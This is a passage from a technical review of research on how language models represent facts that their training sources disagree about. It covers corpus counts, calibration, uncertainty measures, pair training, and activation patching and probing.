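*MuLan* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024) classifies facts by what they are about instead of by their edit history. Its dataset covers 35 relations from Wikidata. Twelve have one lasting answer, ten have several lasting answers, such as the countries that border France, and thirteen have an answer that changes, such as a footballer's team. The relations with several lasting answers are a useful control because they also give a model several possible continuations, none of them out of date.

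The six models again have about 7 billion parameters, and three of them are base models. Fierro and colleagues measured confidence as the probability of the first token in the greedy answer. Accuracy is an F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words and runs from 0 to 100. Each cell shows confidence, then accuracy.

| Model | One lasting answer | Several lasting answers | Changeable answer |
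|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (base) | 0.41 / 55 | 0.36 / 49 | 0.27 / 25 |
| Llama-2 (base) | 0.55 / 59 | 0.41 / 51 | 0.28 / 27 |
| Falcon (base) | 0.37 / 51 | 0.26 / 45 | 0.19 / 17 |
| Alpaca | 0.75 / 53 | 0.66 / 50 | 0.54 / 32 |
| Llama-2 Chat | 0.88 / 56 | 0.83 / 51 | 0.79 / 32 |
| Falcon Instruct | 0.48 / 48 | 0.39 / 45 | 0.28 / 24 |

Every model was least confident about changeable facts. The base models' average confidence on these facts nearly equaled their average accuracy, as expected if they were calibrated. Llama-2 Chat averaged 79% confidence but 32% accuracy. The comparison is crude, because the first token of an answer can be right when the rest is wrong, and the averages can match even when confidence in individual answers is too high or too low. It is still about the closest thing to a calibration test on changed facts, and nobody seems to have run a proper one on disputed facts.

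The lower confidence could come from old and new answers sharing the probability, but accuracy fell just as much, so the models may simply not have learned these facts. The three groups also contain different relations, and Fierro and colleagues note that the easiest relations to predict, such as a person's native language, have few possible answers.

DynamicQA avoids this problem by using the same relations for static and changing facts. When Dey and colleagues applied MuLan's confidence measure to DynamicQA's questions, the difference reversed slightly. Llama-2's confidence was 0.21 on static facts and 0.23 on changing ones, and the other three models showed the same small increase. We can't tell from these two datasets whether the drop in MuLan comes from the kinds of relation it contains or whether DynamicQA's edit counts are too poor a proxy to reveal a real effect.

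Findings also differ on which facts models update more readily. Fierro and colleagues selected facts that a model already answered correctly and confidently, then prompted it with "Imagine that" followed by a different answer. Llama-2 adopted the new answer for 73% of changeable facts and 57% of facts with one lasting answer. Five of the six models updated changeable facts more readily, whereas Marjanović and colleagues found the opposite.

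Dey and colleagues ran each study's test on the other's questions. With MuLan's facts, changeable answers were easier to update by either measure. With DynamicQA's facts, three of the four models updated changing facts less often than static ones, and the fourth showed almost no difference. So the disagreement between the studies comes largely from their choice of facts. The results also vary by model. Among three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, only the one with 4 billion parameters updated changeable facts clearly more often. In the 1 billion and 12 billion parameter models, the success rates for the two kinds of facts differed by less than a percentage point.

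MuLan offers some evidence of a separate internal sign, the last of the four possible outcomes described at the start. Fierro and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the models' activations to tell changeable facts from lasting ones. The classifiers distinguished changeable facts from those with several lasting answers with 74% to 88% accuracy on relations that were not in their training data. A classifier given only the prompts' wording reached 60%. So the activations carry information about whether a kind of fact tends to change, but this information does not show whether texts disagree about a particular fact, such as the composer's birth year.

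### Counting assertions in the training text

Researchers can now measure disagreement in training text more directly than through edit histories or relation types, because the training text of some open models is public and indexed for search. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) describes one such index, infini-gram, which takes about thirty milliseconds to count how often an exact sequence of tokens occurs in the corpus of OLMo 2 or Pythia.

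Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, compared such counts with the output probabilities of Pythia models with 13 million to 12 billion parameters. They paired phrases from questions with related phrases from the answers, and counted the training documents that contained both phrases in each pair. They divided this number by the count of the question phrase to estimate how often the answer phrase appears with it. They then calculated the rank correlation between these estimates and the probabilities the models assigned to the answers.

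Wang and colleagues found that the correlation was a little above 0.35 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. This was the strongest correlation among the four tasks they studied, and it rose with model size. They found no significant correlation for translation. They also estimated how much individual training documents had influenced each answer. Documents that contained both phrases had more influence than those with only the answer phrase, which makes it more likely that the counts reflect a cause of the answers.

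This is good evidence that factual answers depend on how often the corpus connects them with the question, but it can't distinguish frequency matching from collapse. As with Krestnikov's counts of pairs won, a model could exaggerate every majority without changing the ranking. Wang and colleagues also counted only the correct answers, so a question on which every text agrees can have the same count as one on which a third of the texts give a different answer.

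In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) trained eight small models on Wikipedia and counted the sentences that named both the subject of a fact and its correct answer. Accuracy was 26% to 33% on facts with fewer than 1,024 such sentences and 79% to 89% on the rest. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports a similar relationship between frequency and accuracy in OLMo across several languages, and the relationship is visible early in training.

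Christoph and colleagues came close to testing disagreement, though that wasn't their aim. Their multiple-choice test scores a full sentence for every candidate answer, so the probabilities of the wrong answers were available. They could have counted sentences for those answers too, though a sentence that names both Berlin and Uganda doesn't necessarily claim that Berlin is the capital of Uganda. Tomov and colleagues did count rival answers when they compared mentions of Elsa and Anna, but both of those answers were right.

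### What OLMo 2 has learned about the current year

A study of verb tense provides the closest match between corpus counts and output probabilities. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) gave models prompts such as "In 1960 there" and compared the probability of "was" and "were" with that of "is", "are" and "will". The first year in which the present and future forms become more probable than the past forms indicates what year the model implicitly treats as the present.

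Texts written at different times use different tenses for the same year. An article from 2018 might say "In 2020 there will be", while one from 2021 might say "In 2020 there were". The training data includes both without reliably indicating when each was written, so the model has to divide its probability between "will be" and "were".

OLMo 2 is trained in two stages, first on a large web corpus and then on a smaller, more carefully selected one. Van Adrichem and colleagues sampled both and counted how often each year occurred with each tense. One method counted only the exact wording of the prompt followed by a verb, and the other counted any sentence that contained both the year and a verb. The table shows the years at which the present and future forms become the most common.

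| | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | 2021 | 2023 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion parameters | 2022 | 2024 |
| Counts of the exact wording | 2020 | 2024 |
| Counts of year and verb in one sentence | 2017 | 2023 |

When the data changed, the models' implied year moved with it. Across 13 base models from several developers, the implied year differed from the end of the training data by an average of 0.85 years.

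Van Adrichem and colleagues also compared the models' full probabilities with the counts of the exact wording. The average cross-entropy was 0.34 to 0.36, which was 0.12 to 0.40 lower than for a baseline that ignored the year. So the models' probabilities follow the counts year by year, much more closely than a general preference for the past tense would. It is less clear how close they come to matching the frequencies exactly, because the paper doesn't report the divergence separately from the entropy.

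The same models behaved differently when asked to state the year outright, with prompts such as "The year is". Before post-training, their greedy answers averaged between 2011 and 2016, while the most frequent year in the data was 2008 in the first stage and 2010 in the second. This mismatch is weak evidence against frequency matching, because the counts were of the phrase "In" followed by a year, which mostly refers to events and is a poor guide to when the text was written. The models gave their chosen year a probability of only about 4% to 6%, so the distribution was very spread out, as one would expect after training on texts from many years.

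Post-training moved the stated year to 2023 and raised its probability to between 52% and 60%. To find out why, van Adrichem and colleagues repeated post-training on the smaller model with altered data. When they shifted all the years in the data by a fixed amount, the stated year moved by about the same amount. Post-training made the answer more uniform even when they removed every example that contained a year. The model then consistently answered 2021, whereas before post-training its answers had varied widely between prompts.

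Van Adrichem and colleagues also asked language models about 18 facts that change regularly, such as the host of the most recent Summer Olympics or the prime minister of Italy. The base models gave the current answer for 4% of prompts and an outdated one for 81%. For the remaining 15%, they named someone or something that had never held the title. After post-training, the models declined to answer 54% of the prompts.

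A model can give an outdated answer without collapsing if its probabilities match how often each answer appears in its training text. Suppose people wrote about "the most recent Summer Olympics" at a steady rate from August 2008 to the end of 2023. Texts from about 60 of those months would name Rio de Janeiro, and texts from about 29 would name Tokyo. A model that matched these frequencies would give Rio about 32% and Tokyo about 16%, with Beijing and London sharing the rest, and greedy decoding would output Rio. Nobody has counted how often OLMo 2's training text names each host or office-holder, so this explanation is a guess. It would account for models that use the right tense for 2023 but name an office-holder from years earlier, since each prompt draws on different texts.

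### Disputed inventions and territories in newer models

Tests on more recent models mostly analyse written replies. In the largest, *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models about 21 disputed inventions and discoveries in twelve languages. They collected 75,896 replies in June 2026 and used another language model to classify each one. Of these replies, 60.5% presented the credit as open, 34.9% favoured one claimant but mentioned a rival or the dispute, and 4.6% gave a single name as settled fact.

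The wording of the questions affected this result. Some named two claimants, as in "Who invented X, A or B?", which indicates a dispute. Of the replies to these questions, 3.1% gave a single name, compared with 11.2% when the question named nobody. The rate also varied by subject, from zero for calculus and 0.8% for radio to 23.6% for insulin, where the Canadian Frederick Banting is far better known than the Romanian Nicolae Paulescu.

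Entropy is hard to interpret when replies mention a dispute. If a model always answers that both Marconi and Popov have a claim to the radio, all its replies mean the same thing and their semantic entropy is zero. A model that says "Marconi" half the time and "Popov" the other half has the maximum entropy for two answers, although each user hears of only one inventor. Low entropy can therefore mean either that a model has settled on one version or that it consistently reports both.

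These disputes are also unusually well documented. Many texts about calculus describe both Newton's and Leibniz's claims to its invention, so a model can reproduce a description of the dispute from its training text. Each text about the composer gives only a year, so a reader can find the disagreement only by comparing them. The invention results are therefore poor evidence that models detect disagreements that no single text mentions.

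As with territorial disputes, the replies varied with the language of the question. Popov appeared in 85% of replies in Russian and 48% of replies in other languages. The aviator Alberto Santos-Dumont appeared in 81% of replies in Portuguese and 66% of those in other languages. Newton, Bell and the Wright brothers appeared in nearly every reply in every language. Overall, asking in the language associated with a claimant raised the odds that the reply mentioned that claimant by about 80%, and roughly tripled them when the question named nobody.

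Guey and colleagues think that the amount and framing of text in each language may explain this, but they had no access to the training data, so they used the length of each claimant's Wikipedia article in the language of the question as a substitute. Accounting for article length barely reduced the effect, from 1.59 times the odds to 1.50. An article's length is a poor guide to how many texts credit someone with an invention, so the explanation could still be right.

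*Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern for the war in Ukraine. The positions three models took in different languages correlated with public opinion of Russia in the countries that use those languages, with coefficients of about 0.55 to 0.59. Public opinion is a plausible indicator of what people write, but this study doesn't count texts either.

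A commercial model's reply may not reflect the network's own distribution. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* reports that the Chinese model Qwen3 Max scored zero out of ten on Taiwan's sovereignty in both languages, and attributes this partly to censorship in the service through which users reach the model. Pass-or-fail scoring also hides how a model spreads probability across answers, as it did with the false capitals in Tian and Rizoiu's experiment. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026), for example, records only whether each reply rejects a false account of an event.

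### Counts and probabilities for the same disputed fact

None of these studies counts how many training texts assert each version of a disputed fact and compares those counts with the probabilities a model gives each version. DynamicQA covers disputed facts but doesn't count the training texts behind each version. Wang and colleagues have counts and probabilities, but only for correct answers. Van Adrichem and colleagues have both for competing continuations, but the continuations are verb tenses, not disputed facts. So there is no direct evidence of whether a large model gives the minority version of a real disputed fact a probability of 30% when 30% of the training texts about that fact assert it.

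OLMo 2 and Pythia could be used for such a study because they have open weights and searchable corpora. Counting assertions is the difficult part, because an exact search misses any text that differs in wording or even punctuation. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* therefore treats its counts as minimums. It also notes that the index for OLMo 2 leaves out the separate data used in the last stage of pretraining.

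Such undercounting can make the minority answer look like the majority one. Suppose 70 texts give the composer's birth year as 1871 in varied wording, while 30 copies of one sentence give 1872. A search for that sentence with each year filled in might find only 5 of the texts for 1871 but all 30 for 1872. Counting every document that mentions the composer and a year overcounts, because in some of them the year refers to something else.

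A more reliable method would be to retrieve every passage that mentions the composer and have a language model record which birth year, if any, each passage asserts. People could check a sample of these records. The experimenter would then measure a base model's probabilities for 1871 and 1872 directly, over several wordings of the prompt, which would avoid the temperature and sampling problems in DynamicQA. The probability of a year that no text gives, such as 1873, would show how much probability the model assigns to a plausible guess and serve as a baseline.

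## Whether spread caused by dispute can be told from spread caused by ignorance

Suppose half the texts about one composer give Vienna as the birthplace and half give Graz. A model that has learned this dispute gives each city a probability of 0.5. For another composer, every text gives Graz, but there are too few for the model to have learned this. It has learned that most composers of that time and region came from Vienna or Graz, so it again gives each city 0.5.

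The two output distributions are identical, each with an entropy of one bit, so ten sampled replies about one composer would look like ten about the other. But a user needs to know that sources disagree about the first composer, so checking one more won't settle the matter, while any reference book would settle it for the second. The same problem makes DynamicQA's entropy figures hard to interpret, because the models it tested got most answers wrong and their entropy may reflect ignorance rather than dispute.

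### What the output distribution leaves open

Tomov and colleagues treat the entropy of the true answer distribution, p\*, as aleatoric uncertainty and the model's divergence from p\* as epistemic uncertainty. Total uncertainty is the sum of the two. If p\* is each city's share of the texts, the total is 0.69 nats for both composers, all of it aleatoric for the first and all of it epistemic for the second. The model's output doesn't show this split.

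When every question has a single true answer, the entropy of p\* is zero and spread is a good sign of ignorance. A model that gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each puts at most half its probability on the right one, so its divergence from p\* is at least 0.69 nats. Tomov and colleagues prove a general version of this, and also prove that low entropy usually means low divergence if the model has a low average loss and is often confident. This explains why semantic entropy works well on ordinary trivia questions.

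Neither guarantee holds when p\* can have any shape. The proof starts from an arbitrary output distribution over K answers. If p\* equals that distribution, the divergence is zero. If the only true answer is the one to which the model gives the lowest probability, the divergence is minus the logarithm of that probability, which is at least ln K because the smallest of K probabilities is at most 1/K. The output is the same in both cases, so no calculation that uses only the output can distinguish them.

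Suppose a model gives 1871 a probability of 0.7 and 1872 a probability of 0.3. If the texts split 70/30, the model's probabilities match them exactly and its divergence from the texts is zero. If every text gives 1872, the model is badly wrong and the divergence is −ln 0.3, or 1.20 nats. The entropy of its output is 0.61 nats in both cases, so entropy alone can't distinguish them.

Training several models and measuring how much they disagree doesn't reliably distinguish dispute from ignorance. The usual measure is the entropy of the models' average distribution minus the average of their separate entropies. If one model always answers Vienna and another always answers Graz, this measure reaches its maximum of one bit, which suggests complete ignorance. But if the sources on a composer are evenly split between the two cities, the models' average matches that split exactly. The opposite error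 is also possible, because models trained on similar text can all make the same uninformed 50/50 guess and so show no disagreement.

The proof covers the worst case, but in practice the shape of a distribution can still help tell dispute from ignorance. A model with no information about a composer would usually spread its probability over dozens of birth years. If nearly all of it falls on 1871 and 1872 and almost none on 1873, the model has probably learned both years from text. This doesn't help when only a few answers are plausible, as with the two cities, a yes-or-no question or a territory with two claimants. The proof also doesn't cover the model's activations, which could hold information that the output lacks.

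### Tests on questions with known answer frequencies

To test how well existing measures detect ignorance, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with a known p\*. They started with MAQA and AmbigQA, two collections of questions that have several answers, and used a language model to reword each question to ask for only one. One reworded question is "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?"

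They then searched about 65 million short passages from English Wikipedia for those containing both a keyword from the question and one of the answers. A second language model checked that each passage stated the fact, because a passage that mentions Steve Jobs and Apple may be about his time as chief executive, not its founding. The search found 31 passages for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen. They converted the earlier counts for Elsa and Anna, the princesses in *Frozen*, into probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. The resulting datasets, MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*, have 468 and 2,553 questions. Counts from two much larger web corpora gave similar proportions.

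The table shows how well several measures ranked questions by the true divergence of Gemma 3 12B, a base model. Each score is the probability of ranking two questions in the right order, so 0.5 is chance. Each TriviaQA question has one accepted answer.

| Measure | TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Probability of the most likely reply | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
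| Disagreement among three different models | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Linear probe on activations | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Small neural-network probe on activations | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

The probes read the activations just before the model began its answer. They did little better than the other measures, and the highest probe score across six models and both new datasets was 0.65. On the easier task of separating high divergence from low, they scored 0.64 to 0.71, compared with 0.74 to 0.83 on TriviaQA. So the activations carry some information about the divergence. MAQA\* is a small dataset for training a probe on thousands of activations, and a probe trained to predict divergence might miss a separate sign of dispute.

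The problem was worse in larger models. On MAQA\*, the score for semantic entropy fell from 0.69 for the Gemma model with 1 billion parameters to 0.52 for the one with 27 billion, although on TriviaQA it rose from 0.78 to 0.93. Tomov and colleagues suggest that small models have often learned none of the answers, so their spread does come from ignorance, while larger models have learned more of the answers, so more of their spread is justified.

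On questions with the most evenly spread answers, the measures tended to rank models that knew less above models that knew more. If three answers are equally common, a model that always gives the same one has low entropy but high divergence from that distribution. Low entropy is therefore a good sign when a question has one answer but a bad sign when it has many, and a user may not know which is the case.

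High divergence doesn't always mean ignorance, because a model can learn more than one answer and still collapse onto the majority answer. A model that has learned about both Elsa and Anna but always answers "Elsa" would have a divergence of about 0.9 nats, because Tomov and colleagues assign a probability of 0.01 to answers that never appear in the samples.

The paper's method of estimating the models' distributions may also exaggerate collapse. Its formula weights each of 30 sampled answers by its probability. Probable answers already appear more often in the samples, so unless the code removes repeated answers, this counts probability twice and turns a 70/30 split into about 84/16.

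Two limitations from earlier sections weaken these experimental scores as evidence about disputed facts but don't affect the proof. The answers to these questions don't contradict each other, and even a well-trained model might not approach the corpus proportions.

### Vague questions and conflicting evidence

Goloburda and colleagues tested 16 measures of uncertainty on five post-trained models, using their three versions of each question. They scored each measure by how much answer quality improved when they discarded the most uncertain answers, on a scale where 0 is no better than random and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy scored 0.59 on questions with one right answer and 0.43 on questions with several, and every other measure also scored lower on questions with several.

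A question with several valid answers raises a model's measured uncertainty even when the model knows them all. If the model divides its probability equally among N correct answers, each gets 1/N, and a measure based on the probability of the reply gives an uncertainty of ln N. With eight valid answers, that is 2.08 nats, even though every answer the model gives is correct.

When questions were too vague to answer, the models almost never asked what the user meant. They chose one interpretation and answered with less measured uncertainty than on questions they got wrong. This doesn't show that vagueness makes models more certain than they are on clear questions. The scoring counted every reply to a vague question as wrong unless it asked for clarification.

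A system that withholds uncertain answers could mishandle a disputed fact in two ways. If the model gives substantial probability to both 1871 and 1872, it would appear to lack the information, and the system would withhold its answer. If the model puts nearly all its probability on 1871 despite the dispute, it would appear well informed, and the system would let the answer through.

*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) comes closer to real disputes. One of its datasets, NCQA, has yes-or-no questions from fact-checking sources, some with conflicting evidence, such as "Were the Middle Ages the Dark Ages?" In Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy identified the disputed questions no better than chance, scoring 0.50, while a classifier using activations from a middle layer scored 0.60.

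They also trained a classifier for each of five models to detect disputed questions, and the classifiers scored 0.61 to 0.65. The accuracy figures in the paper imply that only 18 of the 100 test questions were undisputed, so each score has a standard error of roughly 0.07. This is weak evidence that the models' behaviour reveals a dispute at all. They didn't check whether the conflicting evidence was in the models' training text.

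Staliūnaitė and colleagues found that information about ambiguity helped to predict errors on AmbigQA. Adding a prediction of whether the question was ambiguous raised semantic entropy's score for Qwen3 14B from 0.42 to 0.51, on the same kind of scale that Goloburda and colleagues used. The gains on NCQA are less meaningful because both "yes" and "no" count as correct on a disputed question, so a system that recognises the dispute can predict from that alone that the reply will be marked correct.

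Another approach is to have a second language model read the sampled replies and work out why they differ. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (Nan, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about who was prime minister of Canada in 1920. Some replies gave the answer as Robert Borden, in office until July, and others as Arthur Meighen, in office from July. The second model could infer from these dates that the question was ambiguous, because each man held the office for part of the year.

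The replies in this example show why they differ. Ten replies that gave only 1871 or 1872 would not, and the second model would have to infer the reason from what it learned about the composer in training. Nan and colleagues' categories are an ambiguous question, missing knowledge, or both, and none covers sources that contradict each other.

In *From Answers to Interpretations*, Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) have a model list the possible meanings of a question rather than answer it. This detected ambiguous questions slightly better than methods that compare answers (a score of 0.63 against 0.61). They explicitly exclude clear questions with several valid answers. "When was the composer born?" has only one meaning, so listing its meanings wouldn't reveal that the sources disagree on the date.

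### Predicting a second answer

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) shows why collecting a second answer helps distinguish dispute from ignorance. Suppose a model looks at an X-ray and gives a 50% probability that the bone needs a cast. The scan may be ambiguous even to doctors, or clear to doctors but not to the model. If one doctor labels each scan, half the labels are "cast" in both situations. If two doctors label each scan independently, they disagree on half of the ambiguous scans but never on the clear ones.

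*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a training method. The researchers train a model on questions that each come with two independently drawn answers. The model predicts the first answer, then predicts the second with the first as input. They compare this to a student peeking at someone else's answer, which helps only if the student doesn't already know the answer.

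In the example of the two composers, the model first gives Vienna a probability of 0.5. It is then given "Vienna" as the first answer and predicts the second. If it has learned that the sources are evenly split, the probability stays at 0.5, because one more source for Vienna adds no information. If it has learned that sources always agree about a composer of this kind, but not which city they give, it copies the first answer and the probability of Vienna rises to 1.

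Two formulas use this change. If P(y) is the probability of an answer y, and P(y | y) is its probability as the second answer when it was also the first, then

V = P(y) × (P(y | y) − P(y))

C = P(y) / P(y | y)

V estimates the average squared difference between P(y) and the answer's true share. C measures confidence and equals 1 when the model's probability is exactly right. Johnson and colleagues prove that both work as intended if the model's predictions of pairs are calibrated.

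The table shows the formulas applied to three groups of composers. The model can't distinguish composers within a group, so it gives Vienna a probability of 0.5 for each one.

| Sources for the composers in the group | Both answers are Vienna | P(Vienna \| Vienna) | V | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every composer's sources split 50/50 | 25% | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| Half have 90% for Vienna, half have 10% | 41% | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
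| Half have 100% for Vienna, half have 0% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The middle group combines dispute and ignorance. The sources disagree about every composer, and the model doesn't know which city most of them give. The square root of V is 0.4, the distance between the model's 0.5 and the true shares of 0.9 and 0.1.

The value 1 − C is also an upper limit on the rate of replies that no source supports. In the last group it is 50%, and half of the sampled replies would name a city that no source gives. In the middle group it is 39%, although every reply has some support. The limit can therefore be far above the actual rate when sources disagree.

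These results hold on average over questions that the model treats alike, so they can't be used to certify the answer about one composer. Ahdritz and colleagues extend the method to more than two answers per question, which shows in more detail how the true shares vary within a group, though two answers are enough for some measures of spread.

The two answers in each training pair must be drawn separately. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) proves that a model trained on pairs made from a single answer can estimate only its total uncertainty. If both answers in every pair are the same, the model learns always to copy the first, so any spread caused by dispute appears to be caused by ignorance.

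*Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (2025) defines the two kinds of uncertainty similarly, for language models that predict a person's future answers from earlier ones. Epistemic uncertainty is the part that would disappear after enough answers from the same person. In the composer example, reading more sources would remove all the uncertainty about the second composer's birthplace but none about the first's.

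Johnson and colleagues' most thorough test used images with labels from more than 50 people each. Their best model estimated its average squared error at 0.054, close to the actual 0.052. The disagreement among eight ordinary networks gave an estimate of 0.014, when their actual error was 0.053. On a harder version of the task, the actual errors rose to about 0.15 for both. The best model's estimate rose to 0.153, while the group's stayed at 0.014.

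Johnson and colleagues also trained a language model with 19 million parameters to respond to requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π". Its training text had two randomly chosen true statements for each request, such as that the digit is 6 or that it is even. They then sampled 120 replies for each of the first 3,000 digits. The share of false replies was usually at or slightly below 1 − C, as the theory predicts. Using C to decide which replies to discard kept more replies, with fewer errors among them, than grouping replies by meaning did.

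C also exceeded 1 for some replies, which is impossible in a calibrated model, and in rare cases it reached about 10,000. Calibration is harder for pairs of sentences than for pairs of image labels. The experiment shows that the method can separate variety from ignorance in text. However, the statements about a digit are all true at once, and the model is tiny by current standards.

### Using the idea in large language models

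Iterative prompting is a version of the idea that requires no extra training. The experimenter puts a possible answer in the prompt and checks how much the model's own answer changes. Tomov and colleagues tested this method with Gemma 3 12B, and it scored 0.90 on TriviaQA, 0.60 on MAQA\* and 0.66 on AmbigQA\*, at most slightly better than semantic entropy. Staliūnaitė and colleagues found that it was close to random at predicting Qwen3 14B's errors on AmbigQA, with a score of 0.01 compared with 0.42 for semantic entropy.

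These failures aren't evidence against pair training, because an ordinary model hasn't learned to treat an answer in the prompt as a random draw from the sources. It may repeat the answer because prompts often contain relevant information, as in the experiments on context-memory conflict. Training on pairs teaches the model how much a first answer reveals about a second.

*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that disagreement between models identifies wrong answers well when a single model's answers vary little. The advantage shrinks when they vary a lot, as they would for a 50/50 split. Comparing models therefore seems to help least in the cases where we most need to tell dispute from ignorance.

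A method based on the model's gradients, which show how its output responds to small changes in its parameters, has had modest success. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) tested it on TruthfulQA, where popular misconceptions compete with accepted answers. Adding an estimate of epistemic uncertainty to one of aleatoric uncertainty raised the score from 0.60 to 0.63 on TruthfulQA but brought no significant gain on TriviaQA.

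For disputed facts, the training text could supply the pairs. A developer could find the passages that give the composer's year of birth, draw two at random and use their years as the two answers. If 70% of the passages gave one year and 30% gave another, the answers would agree 58% of the time. If all the passages gave the same year, the answers would always agree. A model trained on many of these pairs could learn which kinds of facts tend to have conflicting sources, and perhaps also memorize particular disputes.

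Each pair would have to be drawn from all the passages. Two passages from the same website agree more often than two random ones, so drawing both from one site would teach the model to copy too readily, which would make disputes look like ignorance. Facts mentioned only once or twice would provide few usable pairs, but these are the facts models most often don't know.

Checking the result would require only a few answers per question. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) describes a method that slightly perturbs a model's predictions, then corrects its uncertainty estimates using two answers per question. The remaining error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes about four times as many questions.

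Even if a model passed this check, its output would reflect only how the texts divide. It could correctly show a 70/30 dispute without indicating that every instance of the minority version was copied from a single source.

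## Where competing versions sit inside the network and whether the minority one can be recovered

A model that always answers 1871 may have lost the minority answer, 1872, or it may still store 1872 but never output it. The replies are the same in both cases, so researchers have searched for competing versions in the network's activations.

### Reading and changing activations

The language models in these studies are transformers, which keep a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token in the text. Each vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to it. Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, a readout step converts the last token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

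The logit lens applies this readout to intermediate layers. For example, a researcher takes the vector after layer 20 of 48, skips the remaining layers and computes probabilities directly from it. Repeating this at every layer shows where 1871 and 1872 gain or lose probability. The results are less reliable in early layers because training fits the readout to the last layer's output.

Activation patching, which Niwa and colleagues used in their experiment on date cues, tests which activations cause an answer. The researcher copies some activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another. If replacing only one attention head's output changes the answer from 1871 to 1872, the new output was enough to cause the change.

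Probes are classifiers trained on a network's activations, using examples with known labels, such as true and false statements. Most are linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results. If a probe succeeds, the activations contain information related to the label, but the network may not use that information, and the probe may rely on something that only tends to accompany the label.

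### Two universities for the same person

In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou invented 2,000 people and wrote a short biography of each in the style of Wikipedia. For 1,000 of them, they added a rival biography with a different university or employer. One biography of Niels Cavalli gives the University of Ukopnwm, for example, and the other gives the University of Ohfgrgr. Each invented name starts with a different token, so the probability of that first token shows how strongly the model favours that version.

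They further trained four models with 1.2 to 4 billion parameters on all 3,000 biographies. They also trained a twin of each model on only the 2,000 original biographies. The prompts repeated the beginning of a biography and stopped just before the name of the university or employer.

In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the entropy computed with the logit lens falls similarly in both twins until about layer 40. It then continues towards 0 in the twin trained without contradictions and rises towards 1 in the other. The other three models show a similar pattern. Pham and colleagues infer that a model forms a prediction early and that the conflicting version affects it only in the last few layers. That is plausible, but entropy doesn't show which token is most probable, so the low entropy around layer 40 could come from a high probability on a token that is neither university.

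The paper gives no unit for this entropy, and the unit affects what a value near 1 means. An even split between two answers has an entropy of 1 bit, or 0.69 nats. A value near 1 therefore fits two universities with about equal probability if the unit is bits, but in nats it would mean that other tokens also have a substantial share.

Another of their measurements is easier to express in bits. In GPT-2 XL, the probabilities of the two versions differed by an average of 0.27. If the two versions share all the probability, this is a split of about 64/36, with an entropy of 0.95 bits (0.66 nats). On prompts with different wording, the average difference was 0.36, or a split of about 68/32.

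These differences also help distinguish frequency matching from collapse. Because the two versions appeared equally often, frequency matching would produce a difference of 0, while complete collapse would produce one near 1. GPT-2 XL's average difference was much closer to 0, although the average could include some people for whom the model had collapsed onto one version.

### Switching the answer to the other version

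Pham and colleagues wanted to find out which parts of the network decide the answer. They took the cases in which a model gave the rival version (between 474 and 503 of the 1,000 people) and tried to make it give the original.

They first replaced one layer's entire attention output. The replacement came either from a prompt about another person with the same original university or employer, or from the twin that had never been trained on the rival version. Replacing the best layer, which was always one of the last few, switched 21% to 24% of answers in GPT-2 XL and 59% to 73% in the other models.

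Working with individual heads was more effective. For each person, the researchers identified the 30 heads that added most to the score of each version. They either removed the heads that supported the rival, by setting their output to zero, or amplified those that supported the original. To amplify heads, they recorded the heads' outputs in one run of the prompt, then ran it again with those outputs multiplied by five. "Specialised heads" in the table are the 7 to 14 per person, on average, that remained after the researchers excluded heads supporting both versions. The table shows the percentage of answers that switched.

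| Model | Removing 30 heads, invented people | Removing specialised heads, invented people | Amplifying 30 heads, invented people | Amplifying 30 heads, DynamicQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 64.6 | 66.9 | 96.0 | 77.7 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | 43.2 | 84.0 | 91.5 | 57.3 |
| OPT (2.7 billion) | 47.6 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3 (4 billion) | 42.5 | 81.7 | 83.9 | 48.3 |

Amplification has the highest success rates, but removal is the best evidence that a model still stores the version it didn't give. When the researchers removed the specialised heads that supported the rival version, the model gave the original in 67% to 99% of cases. If the model had lost the original, removing those heads should have produced an arbitrary name, which would rarely have been right because the researchers had invented 25 universities and 32 employers.

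Patching is weaker evidence that the model stores the original version, because the copied activations already carry that version from somewhere else. Amplification uses only the model's own activations, but the researchers choose heads by how strongly each one promotes the desired answer. Scaling up 30 such heads might make a university the model's top answer even if no biography connected it with the person. Trying to steer the model towards a third university would show how often this happens.

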